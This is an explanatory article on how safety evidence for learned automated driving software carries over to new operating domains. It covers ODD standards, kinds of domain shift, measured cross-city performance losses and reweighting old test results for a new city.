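# Certifying learned autonomy software for use beyond its validated operational design domain

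## What does a safety approval cover, and what lies beyond it?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle. Robotaxis have one, and so do some private cars, for motorway driving. Developers build each system for particular conditions, such as certain kinds of road, a range of speeds, and daylight or light rain, and they collect their safety evidence under those conditions. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. Operators soon want to use the system in other cities, in winter or on motorways. It is hard to establish whether a system with good evidence in one domain is also safe in another, and hardest for software whose behaviour comes from training data.

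Most of the vocabulary comes from standards. *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the *dynamic driving task* as steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. At level 3 on the usual scale of automation, a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, everyone in the vehicle is a passenger, so the system must stop the vehicle without their help.

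Approval rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. ISO's definition includes the words "in a given environment", which limit the argument to that environment. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* describes the ODD as a way to limit both the safety case and the testing behind it, provided that the system never leaves the ODD. For instance, a developer who restricts a system to motorways needs far less evidence about pedestrians at junctions. In many countries, a public authority examines and certifies a vehicle type before sale, a process called *type approval*. Elsewhere, the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles. Under both arrangements, the finding of safety covers only the stated conditions.

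Hand-written software is easier to move to a new place than learned software, at least in principle. An engineer who writes a rule for braking distance can state what it assumes about tyre grip and speed. A reviewer can check the code against the specification, and a tester who finds an error can look for the faulty line. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) explains why this process does not work for a neural network, using a toy system that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Training adjusts many parameters, whose individual meanings nobody knows, until the network correctly sorts as many of the training pictures as possible. If it then labels a cat as a dog, there is no faulty line to repair. Testers can only estimate how often it makes such errors, and the estimate applies to the population of pictures from which they drew the test.

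Driving software that contains trained models (a *learned stack*) has the same property, whether the models handle only perception or everything from camera image to steering command. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that machine learning assumes the population behind the data stays fixed. Moving the software to another city deliberately breaks that assumption. Hand-written software fails in unfamiliar places too, but a reviewer can at least ask which of its written premises no longer holds.

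### Writing down the domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions include weather, fog and dust, light, and data connections. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle's own speed. Each heading has attributes and sub-attributes, and the developer states which values the system can handle. Much of the scheme comes from Khastgir's (2020) *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, a British specification numbered PAS 1883. BSI (2025), the British standards body, has since turned it into guidance on applying the ISO standard.

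An invented robotaxi, which will serve as the example from here on, might have this entry:

| Attribute | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Distributor and minor roads | Motorways |
| Lanes | Traffic and bus lanes, at least 3.0 m wide | Tram lanes, narrower lanes |
| Surface | Asphalt, concrete | Cobblestones, gravel |
| Surface condition | Dry, wet | Standing water, snow, ice |
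| Rainfall | Below 2.5 mm/h | 2.5 mm/h or more |
| Other road users | Cars, buses, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians | Animals |
| Vehicle speed | Up to 60 km/h, or 40 km/h in rain | Anything faster |

The rainfall limit is the top of the "light rain" band in Khastgir's specification, where moderate rain runs to 7.6 mm/h and a cloudburst begins at 100 mm/h. Rain varies over seconds and tens of metres, so a developer must also state the period and area over which the limit is averaged. The vehicle may still meet much heavier rain than the average for a while.

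Under ISO 34503, an entry that permits a broad attribute also permits everything beneath it in the hierarchy, so a bare "rain: yes" would allow cloudbursts. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive development and testing, distinguishes *permissive* definitions, which allow whatever the developer leaves unmentioned, from *restrictive* ones, which forbid it. A restrictive definition is the safer default, but taken literally it would exclude every street with an unlisted feature, even the colour of the house fronts, so somebody still has to judge which unlisted features matter. In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, its format for exchanging such definitions between computer programs (ASAM, 2025).

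Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, also gives a mathematical definition, built from statements that each have an attribute, a relation and a value. The worked example has three: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, speed < 60 km/h. The *operational domain*, meaning the surroundings in general, consists of all the combinations of values that the attributes can take. The ODD is the part of it in which the system may drive, here the part where all three statements are true. Shakeri argues that ISO's "ODD taxonomy" is a taxonomy of the operational domain, because an ODD belongs to one particular vehicle system and changes whenever its sensors change. In practice, the same street can lie inside one vehicle's ODD and outside another's.

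A *scenario* adds behaviour to these conditions. For example, a T-junction with passenger cars is part of an ODD, and it becomes a scenario when a car turns across the robotaxi's path. Testers work scenario by scenario, and ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to engage.

### Permitted conditions and their frequency

A planner can compare a city's conditions with a vehicle's capabilities when both are defined in the same format. In ASAM's example, the city has traffic at up to 60 km/h, dense traffic at times, cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle drives at up to 50 km/h and copes with medium traffic density, but cannot handle cyclists, fog or snow. The speed difference is acceptable because a slower vehicle can still cope with faster traffic around it, but the other gaps mean the vehicle may not drive itself there.

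The comparison is useful for finding conditions that the vehicle's list lacks. But because ASAM's format classifies every situation as either inside or outside the ODD, the comparison cannot show that a condition on both lists is rare in one city and routine in the other.

Frequency matters because a failure rate is an average. Divide the permitted situations into classes, and let pᵢ be the share of class i in all the driving and fᵢ the probability of failure within that class. The overall failure rate is then

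F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ.

The ODD determines which classes may appear in the sum, but not their shares. In Wiesbrock's cats-and-dogs example, the network recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%, though neither has made a mistake. With dogs and cats in the ratio found in Germany, about three to four, accuracy is 90.7%. For the robotaxi, suppose the software fails once per million scenarios on dry roads and six times per million in light rain (these numbers are invented). The overall failure rate is 1.1 per million in a city where 2% of scenarios are rainy and 2.5 per million where 30% are, although the software is the same and every scenario lies within the written ODD.

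ISO 34503 has clauses on scenery, environment, dynamic elements and the format of a definition, but none on how often conditions occur. It lists traffic density only as another attribute with permitted values. ASAM's concept for OpenODD included probability as an optional element. Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every class of situation in the ODD and drawing test cases in those proportions, and reports that even rough estimates give better results than tests that cover all combinations evenly. That seems right for measuring average accuracy, but safety also depends on the consequences of each error. Abrecht and colleagues note that rare events with severe outcomes can matter as much as frequent, milder ones, and are the hardest to capture in any sample.

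### Four ways beyond the validated domain

The same sum helps distinguish four situations that people tend to group together as "leaving the ODD". The names below are working labels, not terms from a standard.

A *new attribute value* is a condition that the old definition excludes or does not address, such as snow. In the formula, it adds a class whose failure probability nobody has measured. New values can also appear in a familiar city. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers had not foreseen. Many training datasets lacked them, so perception software would generally have mistaken the riders for pedestrians.

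In a *new mix*, the conditions are all familiar but occur in different proportions. The failure probability for each class of conditions stays the same, as in the rain example. Extending a service from daytime to the whole night changes the mix even if the location stays the same. If the developer has good estimates for each class, they can use the new proportions to recalculate the average. But the estimate for a class that was rare in the old domain is usually poor, because so few tests fell into it.

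A *new place* can match the old one on every written attribute and still differ in ways that affect a trained model, so the failure probabilities change while the labels stay the same. To rule this out, Wiesbrock would ideally keep dividing the classes until failure is equally likely for every case within a class, but he concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The reason, according to Abrecht and colleagues, is that the written ODD is a coarse description in words, while the network receives pixels, whose possible combinations are practically infinite. Two streets can therefore share a description and produce quite different images. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) states more generally that ODDs "necessarily remain approximations" of real conditions. Some definitions name a geographical zone,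 which makes another city formally a new value of the zone attribute but does not show what the old zone had that the new one lacks.

An *excursion* is an unplanned event during operation in which conditions around the vehicle move outside the ODD. The developer has to show that the vehicle recognises the approaching boundary in time and then slows down, hands over or stops safely, but not that it drives well in a flood, for example. Recognising the boundary in time is itself a technical problem. ISO 34503 lets developers add a time element to a boundary, such as permitting up to two minutes of heavy rain, so that a passing shower does not strand a vehicle in traffic.

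All four concern the surroundings. Changes to the software or the vehicle are separate, but they often happen at the same time, because a developer preparing for a new city will retrain the models on data from it and may add or move sensors. Retraining can alter every failure probability in the sum, including those for the old city, so results from a million scenarios run with the earlier version may not hold for the new one. If the domain and the software change together and failures rise, an operator can't tell from the totals alone which change was responsible. To find out, the operator also has to run the new software in the old city or the old software in the new one.

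### One robotaxi, two cities

Suppose the robotaxi above is approved for a dry city with broad, modern streets, and the operator proposes to use it in an older, much wetter city.

| Difference in the second city | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Rain of 5 mm/h on many winter days | New attribute value |
| Cobbled streets in the old town | New attribute value |
| Tram lanes | New attribute value |
| Light rain on 120 days a year, up from 15 | New mix |
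| Lanes mostly 3.0 to 3.2 m wide, a width that was rare before | New mix |
| Many more cyclists after dark | New mix |
| Stone house fronts, unfamiliar traffic-light housings, drivers who edge out at junctions | New place |
| A cloudburst that floods an underpass in the middle of a trip | Excursion |
| A lens cleaner, and a perception model retrained on pictures of wet streets | None of the four: a change to the system |

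Which row a difference falls in depends on how detailed the developer's ODD is. If the entry had listed types of traffic-light housing, the unfamiliar ones would count as a new attribute value, and comparing the two ODDs would reveal them. A more detailed ODD moves differences out of the "new place" row, where they are easy to overlook, but some will always remain there.

The operator can instead limit service in the new city to the conditions in the old entry, keeping the robotaxis off cobbles and tram lanes and suspending service whenever the rain reaches 2.5 mm/h. The written ODD then changes only in the name of the city. But the vehicles still drive on wet, narrow streets far more often than their record reflects, and they encounter house fronts, signals and driving habits that their training data did not contain. They will also leave the ODD more often, because rain seldom came near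 the limit in the dry old city but may cross it several times in an afternoon in the new one.

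## How much worse does learned driving software perform in places it has not seen?

A robotaxi that moves to a second city may fail more often even if it meets only conditions that its ODD permits, because the chance of failure within each class of situation can change with the place. Researchers have measured that change mainly on public recordings of driving. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), the best controlled comparison so far, found that three driving models scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when their training data left out the test streets. Two of the three also produced about twice as many plans that failed completely. Models that moved between Boston and Singapore made clearly larger errors than at home, and local data or a local map recovered part of the loss. The implications for crashes on the road are much less certain.

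Most of the experiments concern *end-to-end models*, single trained models that turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. *Domain shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

### Why a new place causes errors

One cause is changed appearance. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, took six models trained on nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, and added artificial fog, snow and brightness changes to the camera images. They used two common measures. The *path error* is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took over the next few seconds. The *collision rate* is the share of planned paths that would hit something in the recording. For a planner called DiffusionDrive, the results were:

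| Images | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.57 m | 0.08% |
| Fog | 0.62 m | 0.12% |
| Changed brightness | 0.75 m | 0.20% |
| Snow | 1.03 m | 0.40% |

Every run used the same streets and traffic, so the changes to the images alone caused the losses. The figures are a poor forecast of real winter driving because the image software was at its strongest settings, and adding snow to a picture does not make the road slippery.

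New kinds of object are another cause. A perception network usually picks from a fixed list of classes (UniAD, another of the six models, has ten), and it gives an object outside the list either a wrong label or none. For example, Abrecht and colleagues expected software to mistake electric-scooter riders for pedestrians. None of the cross-city experiments described here isolates this cause, so its share of the losses is unknown.

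Road rules and driving habits change too. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) took driving software trained on traffic in Singapore, where cars keep left, and tested it in a simulated Boston, where they keep right. In one episode, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. The software had learned to keep left, and poor perception can't explain the crash because the simulator supplied the exact positions of lanes and vehicles. Differences in courtesy or assertiveness are harder to measure, and Wang and colleagues say that a map does not capture them.

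Finally, a model can memorise particular locations. If it passed a junction during training, it may associate the buildings there with the road layout, and then plan partly from that association instead of from what the cameras currently show. This improves results only on streets the model was trained on, so performance can drop in a new city even if it is no harder to drive in than the old one.

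### Memory of particular streets

The evidence on memory comes mostly from NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from recordings made in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The model receives the sensor data from one moment and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The first version, NAVSIMv1, scores the result as

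score = 100 × N × D × (weighted average of T, P and C).

N penalises collisions that are the car's own fault, and D is zero if the car leaves the drivable area. T rewards leaving enough time before a possible collision, P rewards progress, and C rewards comfort. Because N and D multiply everything else, a small error can greatly reduce the score. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, two models planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, and their scores fell from 98 to 0.

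Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the benchmark's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They therefore divided the recordings again by district, so that training and testing both cover all four cities but use different streets. This reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They trained one version of each model on the original division and another on the new one.

Testing each version on its own test set, as a benchmark would, does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar places, because the two sets contain different scenes. Las Vegas, for instance, supplies 34% of the original test set and 56% of the geographic one. Ego-MLP, a baseline whose only input is the car's own motion, scored 2.3 points higher with the geographic training and test sets. It has no sensors with which to recognise a street, so the new test set must differ in difficulty, or the new training set must suit it better.

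The second scheme avoids unequal test sets by scoring both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The training data in the original division may still include other drives past the same places, while the training data in the geographic division does not.

| Model | Input | Change, each version on its own test set | Score on the same scenes, original → geographic | Change | Plans scoring zero |
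|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | −2.1 | 87.5 → 81.4 | −6.1 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser (LTF) | Cameras | −0.3 | 81.0 → 77.2 | −3.8 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | Cameras | −1.4 | 93.2 → 89.7 | −3.4 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | No sensors | +2.3 | 64.3 → 62.8 | −1.5 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP's loss of 1.5 points is a rough estimate of the effect of the other differences between the two training sets. Subtracting it leaves a loss of about 2 to 4.5 points for the models with sensors. The correction is crude because a model with cameras may respond differently to a changed training set.

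Most of the gap in average scores comes from additional plans that scored zero. The share of such plans about doubled for DiffusionDrive and DrivoR. Among plans that did not fail completely, the geographic versions scored at most 1.4 points lower. For a safety assessment, a rise in complete failures is more worrying than a slight decline everywhere. Almost half of DiffusionDrive's loss comes from plans that left the road by half a metre or more. When DrivoR's plans left the road, it was mostly by less than that, which might mean clipping a kerb or might be harmless, depending on the street.

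To test whether the lower scores simply reflected a worse geographic training set, Poh and colleagues separated the 6,769 scenes where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 m in the same direction from the 1,172 where none had. A generally worse training set would have lowered scores in both groups. DiffusionDrive's gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 elsewhere, and DrivoR's was 4.0 and 0.3. LTF's gap was 5.0 points where a training drive had passed and reversed to −2.8 elsewhere, but the reversal disappears when about ten drives by a single vehicle in Singapore are excluded.

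The maps that DiffusionDrive and LTF draw of their surroundings are also less accurate in places the models have not seen. About 65% of the mapped area is invisible to the cameras. The score for predicted road is its overlap with the true road, where 1 is a perfect match. With the original training set, DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground. With the geographic training set, it scored 0.54 and 0.48. For hidden lane centre lines, the score dropped from 0.35 to 0.10. Each model receives input from only a single moment and cannot draw on what was visible a few seconds earlier, so its information about the hidden road must come from training drives through the same place.

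Dropping the map-drawing task from training did not remove the gap. DiffusionDrive's gap stayed at about 5.5 points and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had such a task, also lost points. The result looks stable across training runs. The researchers trained DiffusionDrive and LTF three times on each division, and the gap was positive in all 18 pairings. They trained DrivoR only once on each, so its figure is less certain.

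An operator may tolerate or even want this kind of memory in a city where its cars drive every day. But the software will then have better safety results on those streets than it can achieve elsewhere. If the robotaxi's models were trained on the dry city's streets, its good record there is partly due to this memory, and no one can tell from the record alone how much.

### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

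A few months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had concluded that memorising locations was unlikely to be the main reason models score well. When they removed Pittsburgh, about 20% of the data, from DrivoR's training set, the model's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They repeated the test with two towns in Bench2Drive, a benchmark in a driving simulator. The model completed 27.7% of routes in those towns without having trained on them, against 24.1% with training.

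Their Pittsburgh test used the second version of NAVSIM, which adds a stage where software reconstructs the street in three dimensions and renders camera images from positions slightly off the recorded path. The model has to plan again from those positions. The traffic also reacts to the car, and the score includes more terms, such as keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights.

In reply, Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two models lost 10.8 and 10.6 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. On the recorded first stage of NAVSIMv2, where traffic did not react, DiffusionDrive and LTF lost more, about 19 and 16 points.

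The two results come from different models, traffic and images, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Recognition may fail on re-rendered images, in which case training in Pittsburgh would give no advantage there. Or the memory may help only near the paths the training cars took. The results may also reflect chance, since it is hard to explain why removing relevant training data would improve a model by 3.7 points. If differences that large arise between training runs, they could hide a real loss.

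DrivoR is probably affected too, since in the comparison by district it lost 9.1 points at the Pittsburgh places that training cars had passed. But nobody in this exchange trained DrivoR without Pittsburgh and then scored the recorded and re-rendered scenes separately, which would be the most direct test. The evidence that memory raises scores on recorded scenes is strong, but it is still unclear whether memory also raises them once a car has left the recorded path, as a car in service soon would.

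The loss of about 11 points also combines two effects, because the models had seen neither those streets nor any other part of the city. The comparison by district better isolates the effect of memory. Removing a whole city is closer to what an operator faces when it expands to a new one.

### From Boston to Singapore and back

The nuScenes recordings allow a more demanding test, because a model can be trained in one country and tested in another. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that also detects objects and draws a map, on the Boston recordings only. In Boston its path error was 0.61 m and its collision rate 0.01%. In three districts of Singapore its path error was 1.06 to 1.32 m and its collision rate 0.10% to 0.51%. The rise in path error is more reliable than the rise in collision rate. The dataset has only about 6,000 validation samples, so a rate of 0.01%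 reflects a handful of paths at most, and a fiftyfold increase from that rate is very uncertain.

SparseDrive then adapted while it processed the new recordings, without labelled data. At each step, the adaptation method compares the car's predicted position with the position it actually reached. It also favours parameter values that make object detection more confident. It adjusts only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters, and keeps an adjustment only if the error in predicted position shrinks.

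*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested transfers in both directions with a small version of SparseDrive. Its method stores typical driving situations, each paired with a path that a human drove. For a new situation, it computes a path from the stored ones, giving more weight to those from similar situations, and estimates how uncertain the result is. The model then trains against these computed paths, with or without recorded human paths from the new city.

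| Transfer | Adaptation | Path error, before → after | Collision rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Holland Village | During use, no labels (Fang and colleagues) | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51% → 0.47% |
| Boston → One-North | Same | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45% → 0.25% |
| Boston → Queenstown | Same | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10% → 0.06% |
| Boston → Singapore | RoCA, no recorded paths | 0.90 → 0.71 m | 0.17% → 0.13% |
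| Boston → Singapore | Ordinary retraining on recorded paths | 0.90 → 0.54 m | 0.17% → 0.11% |
| Boston → Singapore | RoCA with recorded paths | 0.90 → 0.49 m | 0.17% → 0.10% |
| Singapore → Boston | RoCA, no recorded paths | 1.01 → 0.69 m | 0.24% → 0.12% |
| Singapore → Boston | Ordinary retraining on recorded paths | 1.01 → 0.67 m | 0.24% → 0.12% |
| Singapore → Boston | RoCA with recorded paths | 1.01 → 0.51 m | 0.24% → 0.10% |

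The two teams used different versions of SparseDrive and different scoring procedures, so their rows cannot be compared. Within each team's results, adaptation always helped, and recorded local paths reduced the path error most.

The gains from adapting during use may be smaller in practice. A human drove the car in these recordings, so the position it reached contains information about good driving. A car that follows its own model's plan will usually arrive near the place the model chose, even if the choice was bad. Fang and colleagues ran a small test in which the models controlled a simulated car, with noise added to its camera images. Driving scores rose for all five models, but the test covered only ten routes. Where they tried several settings, they reported the best one. One model collided on 80% of the routes both with and without adaptation.

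A small amount of local data is not always enough. Ordinary retraining on a random 5% of the Singapore training samples barely changed the Boston model's path error (0.90 to 0.89 m), and the collision rate rose from 0.17% to 0.20%. Yasarla and colleagues reduced the path error to 0.67 m and the collision rate to 0.14% by combining RoCA training with the 5% of samples their method was most uncertain about. An operator with a limited budget for local driving would therefore gain from choosing its samples carefully, though the result comes from one model and one pair of cities.

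### Adapting from a map alone

Collecting human driving data in every new city is slow, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a map could replace it. Their method, NOMAD, starts with software trained to imitate human drivers in the old city. It builds a simulator from the new city's lane-level map, speed limits and rough traffic densities, then fills the streets with copies of the software. Each copy gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty discourages the copies from straying far from the original imitation of human driving. The copies improve by practising against one another, and this training took about 72 hours on one graphics processor.

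Without adaptation, software trained on Boston traffic reached its destination in 42% of nine-second episodes in Singapore. After adaptation, different versions reached it in 87% to 94%. The share of episodes in which the vehicle left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share with collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. For software trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, adaptation reduced the overall failure rate from 63% to 14%. Adaptation helped much less in Singapore when the software practiced on Boston streets instead of Singapore's.

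Software trained to imitate human drivers in Singapore itself, on the same number of recordings, succeeded in 55% of episodes there, compared with 42% for the software trained in Boston. By that comparison, the change of city lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and much of NOMAD's rise from 42% to around 90% came from additional practice that would have improved a locally trained model as well.

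The test also leaves out most of the difficulties a camera-based system faces. The simulator provides the positions of nearby lanes and vehicles, so fog, unfamiliar buildings and missed detections do not affect the results. In the main results, every moving vehicle ran the same software, so the adapted car did not encounter Singapore's drivers. Wang and colleagues add that the maps lacked some parking and access areas. They present the method as a cheap way to adapt software and say it does not show that the software is ready for deployment.

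In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving*, Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that needed no adaptation to new places. Its input is a simplified view from above, showing the road, the route, other road users and places to stop. They trained it on streets, junctions and roundabouts in the Italian city of Parma, and report that it also drove reliably on multi-lane highways and in separate districts. They credit this partly to the view from above, which contains road geometry but no buildings or weather. That is plausible, since it removes differences in appearance between places. But their two-dimensional simulator had no sensor noise or hidden objects, and other vehicles followed the same programmed traffic rules in training and testing. Wang and colleagues gave their software a similar kind of input, and it still went off course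 when the side of the road changed. Simplifying the input therefore seems to help much more with new streets than with new traffic rules.

### When the score improves and the driving does not

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, show that a score on recorded situations can be misleading. Using nuPlan, the larger collection of recordings from which NAVSIM takes its scenes, they retrained a planner on three of the four cities and tested it in the remaining one, repeating this for each city. They measured the largest sideways distance between the planned path and the line of the starting lane over eight seconds. In Singapore, this distance fell from 8.64 to 5.60 m, which looks like a clear improvement.

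They then ran *closed-loop* tests, in which the planner drove in a simulator where its decisions affected what happened next and other traffic reacted to it. The retrained planner scored 0.598 in Singapore, compared with 0.858 before retraining, and its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 0.97 to 0.76. Retraining would have looked successful if they had tested only planned paths, but closed-loop scores declined in all four cities, significantly in three.

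Part of the problem is that performance is measured by sideways distance from the line of the starting lane, so a car that correctly turns a corner scores badly and a parked car scores perfectly. In separate tests on three maps in Japan, one method that adapts the software during use reached a low sideways distance of 3.37 m by producing nearly the same path in every situation. Another kept the distance low by advancing only 12 m in eight seconds.

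In the Japanese tests, which again assessed only planned paths, retraining with 20 scenes from one suburban district reduced the average sideways distance across the three maps from 12.4 to 6.9 m, even though two of the maps had supplied no training scenes. But when Li and colleagues retrained the planner on only the new scenes, without protecting what it had already learned, its sideways distances in the four original areas rose by more than 20 m in total. Mixing in 200 old scenes limited the rise to 0.9 m. None of the Japanese target scenes contained other vehicles, so these figures provide no evidence about collisions.

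NAVSIM has a related weakness, because a model can score well on it without seeing current traffic. In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from earlier drives near the same spot. This information described the street but not what was happening on it at the time. DrivoR still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers. With neither cameras nor stored information, it scored 72.9. The model can do well without cameras because each test covers only four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often reveal that the human driver had already begun to brake. Cautious driving then avoids most conflicts.

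Driving without cameras worked much less well in closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, where the driving score was 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them. The 3.4 to 6.1 points that models lost on unfamiliar streets were measured on NAVSIM, which mainly tests whether a model knows where the road goes and hardly tests whether it responds to other people. If unfamiliar driving habits cause additional errors, most of those errors would not appear in these figures, and the full loss in a new city could be larger.

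The loss could also be smaller for a commercial service. These research models were trained on public datasets that are small by industry standards: about 85,000 scenes in NAVSIM's training set, around 1,000 short drives in nuScenes, and 3,200 episodes per city in the NOMAD experiments. Several use only cameras. An operator may have far more data, additional sensors, detailed maps and separate safety software, any of which might reduce the loss.

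The collision rates in these experiments do not measure how often a car would crash on the road. When Poh and colleagues trained and tested SparseDrive on geographically separate parts of nuScenes, 1.47% of its plans had a collision within three seconds, compared with 0.18% under the usual split. The two versions were tested on different scenes, which may explain part of the increase. If a car carried out every plan to the end, a rate of 1.47% would mean a collision about every three and a half minutes. But a car on the road keeps revising its plan, and other drivers brake for it, so most of those collisions would not happen, though the experiments provide no way to work out how many would.

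## How can testing show which differences between two domains matter?

An operator can learn more about which differences between its old city and a new one will cause failures by combining a list of those differences with its own test results. The list alone does not show which ones will cause failures, and neither do published performance losses on unfamiliar streets, which come from other software and other cities. The operator estimates how often each kind of scenario occurs in the new city, recalculates the failure rate for that mix, and concentrates new tests on scenarios with few or no earlier results. This works well when only the frequencies have changed. It cannot supply a failure rate for untested conditions, and it gives a wrong answer if familiar conditions are harder in the new city, so the operator also needs some evidence from the new city itself.

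### Comparing the two domains

The operator first compares the domains attribute by attribute. ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the conditions where the vehicle will work. The robotaxi's second city has cobbles, tram lanes and rain of 5 mm/h, all outside its ODD. Unless the operator wants to add these conditions to the ODD, tests only need to show that the vehicle avoids them or stops safely. In conditions that both domains share, the vehicle has to drive well, and the operator needs to know how much of the old evidence applies.

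Measured data can make comparisons between domains more precise. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) divided seven US cities into hexagons about 460 m across and described each by its roads, junctions, population, land use and past crashes. A small neural network learned to group hexagons where human drivers crash about equally often. On the resulting similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Boston and San Francisco scored 0.87, and Austin and Phoenix scored 0.91.

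Jang also estimated crash rates for the driverless cars of Waymo, an American robotaxi company, from 648 crashes reported between June 2025 and April 2026. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, San Francisco 7.0, Los Angeles 7.2 and Austin 10.2. Austin had the highest rate and Phoenix the lowest, despite their similarity score. The true gap may be smaller, because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's cumulative total. That method understates the recent mileage of a fast-growing service and so overstates its crash rate.

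Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single average rate predicted poorly. Models that allowed cities to differ did much better, but adding similarity scores did not improve them. Simulations suggested that such a test would need about twelve cities to reliably detect an advantage from the scores, even if the scores were right. For now, a high similarity score is a weak reason to skip tests in a new city.

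### Reweighting the old results

Suppose the robotaxi's old tests fall into four classes. If qᵢ is the share of class i in the new city and fᵢ is the failure rate measured in the old one, the earlier sum for the overall failure rate becomes

F(new) = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ.

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Class | Failures per 10,000 scenarios | Old share | Contribution | New share | Contribution |
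|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 1 | 70% | 0.7 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Night, dry | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Day, rain | 5 | 8% | 0.4 | 15% | 0.75 |
| Night, rain | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 10% | 2.0 |
| All | | 100% | **2.1** | 100% | **4.0** |

The failure rate nearly doubles. Rainy nights make up a tenth of the scenarios in the new city and cause half of the failures.

Wiesbrock describes an equivalent procedure for existing test results. The tester assigns each old test to its class and weights it by the class's new share divided by its old share. A rainy-night result then counts five times, and a dry-day result 0.71 times. If the tests lack necessary labels, such as the weather, adding them is usually easier than producing new tests.

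The reweighted figure is less certain than the original. If the old evidence consists of 100,000 scenarios, only 2,000 were on rainy nights, and the software failed in four of those. The standard error rises from about 0.5 per 10,000 for the original figure to 1.1 for the reweighted one, mostly because the rainy-night rate is estimated from only four failures. Measuring that rate to within 5 per 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 31,000 rainy-night scenarios by Wiesbrock's sample-size formula.

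The new shares are also estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, suggest traffic surveys, weather archives and expert judgement as sources. Such records usually describe one attribute at a time, but the formula needs the frequency of combinations. In the new city above, 25% of scenarios are rainy and 35% are at night. If rain and darkness were independent, the failure rate would be 3.8 per 10,000. If most of the rain fell at night, so that 20% of scenarios were rainy nights, the rate would be 5.3 per 10,000, even with the same totals for rain and night.

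The shares also have to match the driving the service will do. If people order more taxis when it rains, a weather archive will understate the share of driving done in rain.

### Where the calculation breaks

A class that never occurred in the old tests has no failure rate to reweight. Suppose the operator wants to permit operation in snow, which occurs in 5% of scenarios in the new city. The weight for snow would be 5% divided by zero. The other classes contribute 3.8 failures per 10,000 scenarios, and snow could add almost nothing or far more than the other classes combined.

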